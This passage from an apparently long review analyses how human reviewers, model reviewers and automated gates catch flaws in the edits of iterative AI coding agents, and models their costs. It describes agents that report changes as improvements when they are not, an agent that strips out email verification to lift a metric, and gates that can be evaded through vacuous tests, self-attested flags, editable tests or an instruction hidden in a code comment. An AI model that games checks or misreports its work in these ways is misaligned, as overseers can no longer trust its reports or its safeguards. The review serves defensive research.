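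Combining models looked more useful in another experiment. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) used 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Ten pieces were Python modules, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. The reviewers saw only the finished work.

| Two reviews | Planted errors matched |
|---|---|
| Two by Claude, in fresh sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
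| One by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| Two by GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |

Combining one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review clearly beat using two Claude reviews, but its small lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was a different model. On the Python modules alone, a fresh Claude session had the best balance between finding planted errors and avoiding reports of anything else.

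Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They found 35 of the same errors, compared with the 24 or so (56 × 64 ÷ 150) expected if their successes had been unrelated. This larger overlap meant that a second reviewer added fewer new errors than expected, probably because some errors were easy for both models and others were hard for both.

All of these rates are uncertain. Claude's three fresh reviews of the full set matched 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison uses the best one. With other combinations of runs, the mixed pairs matched as few as 44.7% of the errors and the Claude pairs as few as 30.0%. A program did the matching, and it could count a finding as correct if it pointed to the right line but described the wrong problem. It may also have missed some correct findings, because many of Claude's reviews were in English and the list of errors was in Korean.

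Few of the planted errors concerned security, but one type, a missing function, resembles a deleted defence. Claude found the missing function in 19% of reviews and GPT-5.4 in 21%, compared with 48% and 58% for factual errors. Human reviewers also had difficulty noticing a missing check for negative numbers. A reviewer of repeated edits has an advantage over Song's reviewers because it can compare the code with an earlier version that still has the defence.

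Asking a model only for a verdict seems to work badly. Cuadron and Gupta asked agents whether finished code from their long chains was correct, and the agents were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Sion and April's reviewers did much better, but those reviewers wrote tests, which the researchers ran. The services under review were also smaller and more precisely specified, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the tests.

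A team that uses a model's verdict can also require the change to pass the fixed checks. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) point out in *Bounded Loops* that the added reviewer then can't let through anything the fixed checks reject. It can only block more changes, including some good ones. Hiding an instruction to the reviewer in a code comment therefore wouldn't help an attacker pass the fixed checks, but it could stop the reviewer from catching a flaw that those checks miss.

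### Losing sight of the same flaw

A reviewer that runs after every edit should give the same answer about a flaw that hasn't changed. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, found that agents often don't. They took software projects in which an agent had found a known vulnerability, then ran the same agent on the versions just before and after. Those versions worked the same way and also contained the vulnerability, but the agent sometimes missed it.

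In Mongoose, a networking library, the two versions differed by one small reorganisation. A developer had moved some code for copying and sending data into a separate function, which put two related calls in different files. The agent found the flaw in the earlier version, but in the later one it followed false leads until its budget ran out.

Chance could explain some of these changes. The researchers started from versions where the agent had succeeded, so some failures on neighbouring versions were likely even if the code differences had no effect. Their larger test gives better evidence. They made common kinds of edit to C and C++ projects without changing the programs' behaviour or removing the flaws, and GPT-5.6 Sol's average success rate fell from 63.3% to 36.8%.

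Even with four times the budget per task, the success rate on a selection of the edited projects was about 20 percentage points lower than on the originals. The gap stayed the same when the researchers averaged up to nine runs, so the drop wasn't a fluke. However, these averages don't show whether combining the findings of nine runs would catch more flaws.

For a gate, unstable detection causes errors in both directions. Suppose a program has one old flaw, and a reviewer has a 60% chance of finding it in any version. An edit leaves the flaw untouched:

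| Before the edit | After the edit | Chance | What the gate concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Found | 36% | Nothing changed |
| Missed | Missed | 16% | The program is clean |
| Found | Missed | 24% | The edit fixed the flaw |
| Missed | Found | 24% | The edit added the flaw |

In this invented case, the gate would reject about one in four harmless edits and wrongly record a repair for about as many. A real gate may do better, because reviewing a small change is probably easier than searching a whole project for a memory error.

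A gate could avoid much of the problem by saving any input an agent produces that triggers a flaw. It could then run that input on every later version without finding the flaw again. Zhu and colleagues did this to confirm that the neighbouring versions were still vulnerable. But a saved attack can stop working because the program's input format has changed, so a failed attack doesn't always mean the flaw was repaired.

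### Agents that approve their own work

An agent's report that a change is an improvement may carry no information. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit a website to increase sign-ups. A simulation of visitors counted the sign-ups, and the agent had no access to it. In each of 54 editing cycles, the agent claimed that its change would help, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of the cycles.

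The researchers compared three gates, with three runs of six cycles each. The website started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

| What decided whether to accept a change | Accepted changes that didn't help | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the change | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The measured number of sign-ups | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

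The gate that relied on the agent's report accepted everything. The site improved at first, when there were obvious problems to fix, but later changes undid part of the gain. The stronger model was more selective but still accepted 40% of the harmful changes and rejected 37.5% of the useful ones. The zero in the last row follows from the rule itself, just as a scan gate always scores perfectly on its own scanner.

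Park and Choi then gave the agent a task with five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as a form with an email field. The stronger model made no mistakes on this task. The gate based on the agent's own report still accepted changes that achieved nothing, which made up half of the total. This was a small pilot unrelated to security, so the percentages won't carry over. But it suggests that a separate reviewer can be reliable when the answer is in the code, such as whether a program still calls `validate_user_input`. Whether a stranger can open a private page may also depend on the server's settings, in which case somebody has to try opening it.

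A gate that relies on a measurement can also approve a harmful change. In one cycle, the agent removed the step in which new users confirm their email address. Sign-ups rose, so a gate based on that number would have accepted the change. The stronger model rejected the change because it would let in unverified accounts. A gate that measures only speed or sales could similarly let an agent remove protections, and a reviewer that considers more than those measures could stop it.

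Some developers separate the model that writes code from the checks on it. Roy (2026), in *The Kitchen Loop*, describes a system that doesn't rely on a model's own assessment of its changes. A fresh evaluator tries the product without seeing the code, other models review the change, and the whole process pauses if quality measures decline. Roy reports a case in which 38 unit tests passed although the feature didn't work at all. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) follows the same principle, but ranks a model's judgement below fixed checks and real tests.

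An outside check helps even when the agent isn't told why its code failed. Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed and allowed one repair after each failed request. The share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59% on average. However, the repairs also added 3 to 9 percentage points to the share of chains in which a working test broke. A gate therefore has to rerun all its checks after a repair, not just the one that failed.

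### How a gate stops working

A gate can become useless without anyone changing it. This invented test is supposed to make sure that every page of a website requires a login:

```python
def test_pages_require_login():
    for page in load_pages("pages/"):
        assert page.requires_login
```

An agent then reorganises the project and moves every page into a folder called `views`. The test finds no pages to check in the old folder, so it passes. It will keep passing however many unprotected pages the agent adds to `views`.

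Bhardwaj and colleagues call this fault vacuity, meaning that a check passes because the thing it should check is absent. The same test also has a fault they call self-attestation. `requires_login` comes from the page's own code, so an agent can set it to true without adding a login. A better test would get the list of pages from the running server, fail if the list is empty, and try to open each page without logging in.

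These faults are easy to overlook. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 faulty checks of this kind in their own catalogue of agent workflows, all of which had passed review. One check, meant to catch invented legal citations, searched only for law reports on a known list, so it never examined a citation to a report that didn't exist.

Anchors can also weaken or expire. In SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, if edits repeatedly violate an anchor but the gate eventually accepts the change, the system lowers the anchor's priority or turns its violations into warnings. This keeps outdated anchors from blocking work forever, but a model that keeps trying to remove a defence could also weaken the anchor protecting it. Low-priority anchors expire after the code they protect has been missing for five iterations, and medium-priority anchors after ten. Later checks then have no record that the defence existed.

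Even a sound check can approve the wrong version of the code. *LoopSkill* (2026) describes how a reviewer's comments or a test report may refer to an earlier version if the agent has since changed the code. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends tying each verdict to the exact version of the code, the checking tool and the environment. Jarmak also warns that a review may be only advisory, in which case a change can go ahead even after the reviewer rejects it.

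The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the gate. If it can rewrite the security tests while it reorganises the code, one edit can remove both a defence and the test for it. Denying the agent write access to the tests prevents this, but then a person or a separate process has to update them whenever the program legitimately changes.

A team can test its gate by deleting a defence from a copy of the program and checking that the gate rejects the result. The team needs to keep inventing new deletions. After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their gates, the gates rejected all 209 damaged examples in their test collection. When they then damaged the work in new ways without changing the gates, the gates accepted 23.3% of the new examples.

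## What each control costs and when one is cheaper

An automated scan may cost a few cents and a careful review by a developer a hundred dollars, so a gate is almost always cheaper to run. But one missed flaw can cost far more than either, so a fair comparison uses the total expected cost of checks, repairs, and damage from missed flaws. Nobody has measured that total for both controls on the same edits. A simple model shows which quantities determine the cheaper control, and recent studies provide rough values for some of them.

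### The cost of one iteration

Suppose an agent makes one edit, and a person or a gate checks it.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| q | Probability that the edit adds a flaw or removes a defence |
| c | Cost of the check, including delay and false alarms |
| d | Probability that the check detects the flaw |
| r | Cost of repairing a detected flaw |
| L | Average cost of a flaw that escapes |

The team pays c for every edit. If the edit contains a flaw, the team also pays r with probability d, or L with probability 1 − d:

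**Expected cost per iteration** = c + q[dr + (1 − d)L]

L is an average over all escaped flaws, including the many that no attacker ever uses. If a flaw has a 1% chance of leading to a $2 million breach and otherwise does no harm, L is $20,000.

With c_h and d_h for the person (h for human) and c_g and d_g for the gate, the person is cheaper when:

c_h + q[d_h r + (1 − d_h)L] < c_g + q[d_g r + (1 − d_g)L]

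c_h − c_g < q(d_h − d_g)(L − r)

The left side of the second line is the extra price of the person. The right side is the saving from the extra flaws that the person catches, each of which costs r instead of L. If the person detects more than the gate, dividing by q(d_h − d_g) gives the threshold:

**The person is cheaper if** L > r + (c_h − c_g) ÷ [q(d_h − d_g)]

An automated gate is cheaper overall than a human reviewer if the gate itself costs less, it detects at least as many flaws, and an escaped flaw costs more than a repair.

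### A hypothetical example

Take invented values: 3% of iterations introduce a flaw, and a repair costs $200. The gate costs $2 per check and detects 40% of flaws, while the person costs $100 and detects 70%. The threshold is then:

200 + 98 ÷ (0.03 × 0.3) ≈ $11,100

The next table gives the expected cost per iteration for three values of L.

| Control | L = $1,000 | L = $20,000 | L = $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
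| None | $30 | $600 | $3,000 |
| Gate | $22 | $364 | $1,804 |
| Person | $113 | $284 | $1,004 |
| Both, if the person catches 50% of what the gate misses | $115 | $286 | $1,006 |
| Both, if the person catches 70% of what the gate misses | $112 | $215 | $647 |

The two rows for both controls differ only in how much the controls' mistakes overlap. In the first row, the person and the gate together detect 70% of flaws, the same as the person alone, so the gate adds $2 to the cost without improving detection. In the second row, their mistakes are unrelated, and together they detect 82%.

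A team that already has a gate needs to know whether adding a person is worthwhile. If the person catches a share s of the flaws that the gate misses, the answer is yes when:

L > r + c_h ÷ [q(1 − d_g)s]

In the example, this comes to about $8,100 if s is 70% and $28,000 if it is only 20%.

The results are sensitive to the inputs. The 3% used for q is close to the share of GPT-5-Nano's steps that raised the count of serious vulnerabilities, but that share covers only what Semgrep detects. Halving q to 1.5% would nearly double the threshold, to about $22,000. The 70% detection rate assumed for the person is generous. In the 2022 experiment by Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, reviewers asked to focus on security detected 54% of the flaws, and using that rate would more than double the threshold. Reviewers who weren't asked to focus on security detected 12%, and at that rate the example's gate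 would be both cheaper and better.

### A gate that detects more

At L = $20,000, the example's gate becomes cheaper than the person once its detection rate rises from 40% to 54%. Each additional ten percentage points of detection saves about $59 per iteration, so a gate that costs $20 instead of $2 is worth the extra money if it detects noticeably more flaws.

Reviewer models may already be that good, at least with ordinary bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested review agents on 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each with a known bug. People had caught half of these bugs in review and the other half only after the merge. With up to five comments per pull request, an agent running Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the first group and 64.2% of the second, or 71.9% overall. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, found 47.7%.

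Comparing the bugs people caught with those they missed gives a rare measure of how far people's mistakes overlap with an agent's. The agent did worse on the bugs people had missed, but it still found most of them. If people catch 70 of every 100 bugs and the agent's detection rate for each group stays the same, the agent misses about 14 of the 70 bugs people catch and 11 of the 30 they miss. A person would therefore catch about 57% of the agent's misses.

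If this agent replaced the gate in the example at the same $2 and did equally well on security flaws, the costs at L = $20,000 would be $157 for the agent alone, $284 for the person alone and $172 for both. Adding the person would save money only if L were above about $23,500.

These figures probably make the agent look better than it is. The results cover bugs in general, and agents did worse when finding a bug required reasoning about distant code, as finding a missing access check often does. On private code from a large company, performance fell by up to 25.5%. The benchmark also doesn't account for the work of reading comments that miss the bug.

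### What human review costs

The hypothetical $100 is a plausible order of magnitude. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites a figure from Google, where a developer spends about 60 minutes actively working on their average change between sending it for review and submitting it. At $100 an hour, that would match the example, but the figure excludes the reviewer's time and includes work on all comments, not just those about security. Monperrus puts reviewing at 10–15% of working hours in large organisations and argues that it is no longer worthwhile, but he doesn't put a value on the flaws it prevents.

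People may also have much more code to read than before. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one year at Meta, the number of lines in each change that people merged rose by 105.9%, and changes per developer rose by 51%. Together, these mean roughly three times as many lines per developer. If reading time grows in proportion to the number of lines, reading everything now takes roughly three times as long.

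Reviewers can respond by reading less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company where AI came to write about 90% of pull requests. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the median reviewer's approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Quick approvals lower c but probably also lower d.

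The delay is harder to estimate. In the same company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* instead found that reviews of agents' pull requests were faster, even per changed line. The company comparison rules out differences between authors, but one company may not be typical.

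Even good reviewers spend most of their time on edits without flaws. In the example, the person catches a flaw in 2.1% of iterations, or one in every 48 reviews, at a cost of about $4,800 per catch. *Who Approved This?* offers a loose comparison from a fintech startup. After the startup began requiring approval from someone other than the author, reviewers requested changes on 18 of 344 pull requests, or one in 19, compared with 12 of 442 before. The increase could be chance, and a request for changes may not concern a real flaw.

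### What automated review costs

The computing itself is cheap. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) measured the cost of adding an external checker that reports rule violations to a coding agent:

| Model | Cost per change without the checker | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | $0.18 | $0.42 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $0.06 | $0.17 |
| Fable 5.1 | $0.91 | $1.73 |

With the checker, costs roughly doubled or tripled, partly because 14–37% of the runs needed a second session, but the increase was at most 82 cents. Sonnet with the checker cost less than a fifth as much as Fable without it and repaired the violations in 90% of its runs. The rules weren't specific to security, and repairs prompted by security alerts can take more work. In the earlier experiments with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, such repairs multiplied output tokens by 1.7 to 9.8.

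A separate reviewer can be cheaper than asking the coding agent to check its own work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) compared 17 ways of checking an agent's work across seven coding models. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software issues. The next table shows twelve of the 17. Gains are average percentage-point changes in the share of tasks solved, and costs are multiples of the cost without the added check.

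| Design | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Cost | Gain on SWE-bench | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to verify, given at the start (2) | 1.2 to 3.3 | 1.03–1.08 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders during the work (3) | 3.5 to 5.4 | 0.90–1.12 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Rejecting the finished work so that the agent rechecks it (3) | 2.1 to 6.0 | 1.60–1.76 | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.48–1.56 |
| Review by a separate model (4) | 5.9 to 9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00–1.04 |

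The other five designs also ask the agent to recheck its finished work, but they don't reject it. Zhang and colleagues call all eight designs completion gates, although no scanner or test decides whether the work passes.

The separate reviewer was Qwen3.7-Plus, whose input tokens cost about a sixth as much as those of the most expensive coding models. It started with a fresh context, could run its own checks and sent its findings back to the coding model. After a rejection, the coding model typically took another 12 to 19 steps on Terminal-Bench. The runs with and without review were separate, so even where the cost ratio was 1.00, small savings elsewhere could have hidden the cost of the review.

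In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Terminal-Bench, adding reviewers raised the total cost only slightly. With one reviewer, the coding agent and the review together cost $0.47 per task, and 62.7% of tasks were solved. With four reviewers working independently, the cost was $0.62 and 65.8% were solved. Yang and colleagues report that using several agents multiplied the cost by 5.55, but they count only the cost of the review. In their tests, prompting the reviewer to explore more of the code was better value, with gains of up to 5.8% for 10% more money.

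These gains concern whether the code does its job. A reviewer that catches a badly formatted output file may still miss a deleted permission check. But even a weak security reviewer could pay for itself, because review by one model seems to have added less than ten cents per Terminal-Bench task. At L = $20,000 in the example, a reviewer that raised no false alarms would recover ten cents by catching one flaw in a thousand.

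False alarms can cost far more than tokens. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test with 65 planted defects and 69 sound changes to scientific code. Earlier checks stopped 18 defects. Eight reviewer models then each caught 31 to 46 of the remaining 47, but rejected 0 to 40 of the sound changes. GPT-5.6 Sol caught the most defects and rejected the most sound changes.

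If each false rejection takes a developer half an hour, or $50, to clear up, a rate of 40 in 69 adds about $28 to the average iteration. Once L passed about $3,100, GPT-5.6 Sol would still have a lower total cost than a hypothetical reviewer that catches 31 of the 47 defects and never rejects a sound change.

The cost c should also include finishing the work that a gate blocks. SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, the gate with recorded defences, left nearly one in four requests unfinished. If each one cost $100 in developer time to finish, that would add about $23 per iteration.

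Automated review can give people more to read. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that maintainers reviewed about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests after open-source projects adopted GitHub Copilot's reviewer.

### How long to wait between checks

A team can save money by checking less often, but later edits may build on a flaw and make it harder to repair. Let w be the repair cost added by each iteration that a flaw stays buried. If a check after every n iterations has a fixed cost c, the average flaw waits (n − 1)/2 iterations, and the cost that depends on n is:

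**Cost per iteration** = c/n + qw(n − 1)/2

The first part falls as n grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives c/n² = qw/2, so the cheapest spacing is:

**n** = √(2c ÷ (qw))

If c is $100, q is 3% and w is an invented $200, the best spacing is about six iterations. Any spacing from three to ten comes within $8 of the minimum cost, so the exact choice hardly matters. For a gate that costs $2, the formula gives a spacing of less than one iteration, so the gate should run after every iteration.

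But spacing saves only the fixed part of a review, such as opening the project and remembering what it does. A reviewer who waits for six edits has more changes to read. Suppose $30 of the $100 is fixed and reading each iteration's changes costs $70:

| Iterations between reviews | Cost per iteration, all $100 fixed | Cost per iteration, $30 fixed and $70 for reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 |
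| 3 | $39 | $86 |
| 6 | $32 | $90 |
| 10 | $37 | $100 |

The best spacing falls to about three iterations, which saves only 14% compared with a review after every iteration. Shukla and colleagues also recommend a limit of three, but the match is a coincidence, since w is an invented figure and a different value would give a different answer. If every version goes live immediately, w must also account for the chance of an attack before the next review. At w = $2,000, the best spacing is one iteration.

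Reading six edits together can take less work than reading them separately, because later edits may overwrite earlier ones, but it can also take more. *Human Oversight and Overload* (Gəruslu, 2026) draws on eight mostly practitioner sources to argue that the effort of checking AI output grows faster than its size, but it provides no measurements. The formula also assumes that reviewers detect flaws equally well in large and small changes. Yang and colleagues found that agents, at least, do worse on larger changes.

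In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens reviewer models use. They ran four review agents and one repair agent on 465 AI-written pull requests, and repeated this with three different models. The reviews took about 85% of the tokens. A pull request with twice as many changed lines used about 25% to 51% more tokens, depending on the model. At that rate, reviewing three equal edits together would take 1.4 to 1.9 times as many tokens as reviewing one, so waiting to review them together could cut the bill by a third to a half compared with reviewing each separately. A review costs so little that this saving is a weak reason to leave flaws in the code for longer.

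Reviewing files with a typical good score for maintainability also used 22–35% fewer tokens than reviewing files with a typical bad score, for pull requests of the same size. This difference disappeared after adjusting for file length, so longer files may explain it. If an agent's edits keep making files longer, each review may cost slightly more than the last. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues didn't judge whether the review comments were correct, so their results give the cost per review but not per flaw caught.

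### Reserving people for risky changes

People could read only the edits most likely to cause harm instead of every third edit. Bhati recommends matching the review to the risk, and Gəruslu advises senior review for security-critical code.

Meta already does this on a large scale. Its system, RADAR, combines fixed rules, a predicted risk score, a reviewer model and tests, and merges changes that pass without the usual human review. As an example of the risk score's accuracy, Adams and colleagues mention a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause production incidents. Suppose a score worked equally well for security flaws in the hypothetical example. The gate checks every edit, and a person who catches half of what it misses reads only the flagged ones. At L = $20,000, the cost per iteration depends on how many of the flaws are in flagged edits:

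| Who reads the edits | Cost per iteration |
|---|---|
| Gate only | $364 |
| Gate, and a person on every edit | $286 |
| Gate, and a person on the 10% with 60% of the flaws | $267 |
| Gate, and a person on the 10% with 30% of the flaws | $321 |
| Gate, and a person on a random 10% | $357 |

Targeted review is therefore the cheapest of these options if the score predicts flaws well. If the flagged edits contain fewer than about half of the flaws, having a person read every edit is cheaper.

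RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. These changes were reverted a third as often as others and caused production incidents one fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects low-risk changes, so lower rates are expected even if its review adds nothing. The paper also reports that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by over 330%, although no time can fall by more than 100%. This presumably means that changes reviewed by people took several times as long.

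A change that removes a security defence could easily receive a low risk rating. RADAR's reviewer model treats removing unused code and refactoring without changing behaviour as signs of safety, although it disqualifies a change if it detects a vulnerability. If an agent deletes a validation function to simplify the code, the change would seem to show those signs of safety. RADAR also requires each of Meta's standard AI tasks to have gone 60 days without causing an incident before it merges changes from that task. But a missing check may cause no incident until someone exploits it, which could take much longer.

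Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposed a similar scheme in June for regulated fields such as banking. It sorts tasks by regulatory impact, closeness to customers, reversibility and data sensitivity:

| Tier | Example | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing the threshold for approving loans | Approves the plan, then the deployment |
| 2 | Changing the transfer screen in a banking app | Approves the deployment |
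| 3 | Adding a field to an internal log | None, unless monitoring finds a problem |

Kang estimates that coding under the scheme would be 84–97% as fast as coding without such oversight. This range is based on assumed speeds and an assumed share of work in each tier, not on a trial.

A sensible label can be wrong, as in the logging example. If an agent adds a password field to an internal log, the task's description still suggests tier 3, and nobody reads the edit before it goes live.

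Kang proposes sending doubtful cases to tier 1, but the published algorithm doesn't always do so. It assigns every non-strategic task that directly affects customers to tier 2 before checking the confidence of the classification. As a result, an internal task with uncertain labels goes to tier 1, while the same task goes to tier 2 if it affects customers directly. This contradicts Kang's claim that higher risk never reduces oversight. Checking confidence first would fix this, but it wouldn't help with wrong labels assigned with high confidence, a weakness Kang acknowledges.

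The scheme can also move a type of task to a less strict tier after 20 clean deployments in a row, if it meets several other conditions. Twenty clean deployments are weak evidence of safety, because a run that long would still occur 54% of the time if 3% of deployments had a flaw that monitoring would reveal.

### What nobody has measured together

A real comparison needs all of the model's values for the same agent and the same series of edits. The available measurements come from different models, tasks and kinds of flaw:

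| Quantity | Closest measurement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flaw per iteration | Increases in serious Semgrep findings | Flaws that Semgrep can't detect |
| Detection by people | Planted flaws in new code | Defences lost over several edits |
| Detection by gates | Flaws in finished programs | Flaws added by one edit |
| Overlap between people and gates | Ordinary bugs found before and after merging | Security flaws |
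| Cost of a check | Authors' hours and agents' tokens | Reviewers' time, delay and false alarms for security checks |
| Cost of repair, and its growth with delay | None | Repair times after different numbers of edits |
| Cost of an escaped flaw | None | The chance and cost of an attack on a particular program |

A direct test is difficult partly because it would have to be large. Repeating Chen and colleagues' 96 chains of ten iterations would produce 960 edits. If 3% of those edits introduced a flaw, there would be only about 29 flaws to detect, and each detection rate would be uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way. Human review of every edit, at $100 each, would cost $96,000.

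Planting flaws would be more efficient. With 100 flawed edits among 200, the uncertainty would fall to about 10 points and the reviews would cost $20,000. But reviewers would see far more flaws than usual and might become more alert. Researchers could estimate the natural flaw rate separately by attacking the programs from chains without human review. They could also leave the same flaw in place for one, three or ten further edits and measure how long each repair takes. The cost of an escaped flaw would still depend on the program, since the same missing check is worth far more to an attacker in a bank's website than in a private script.
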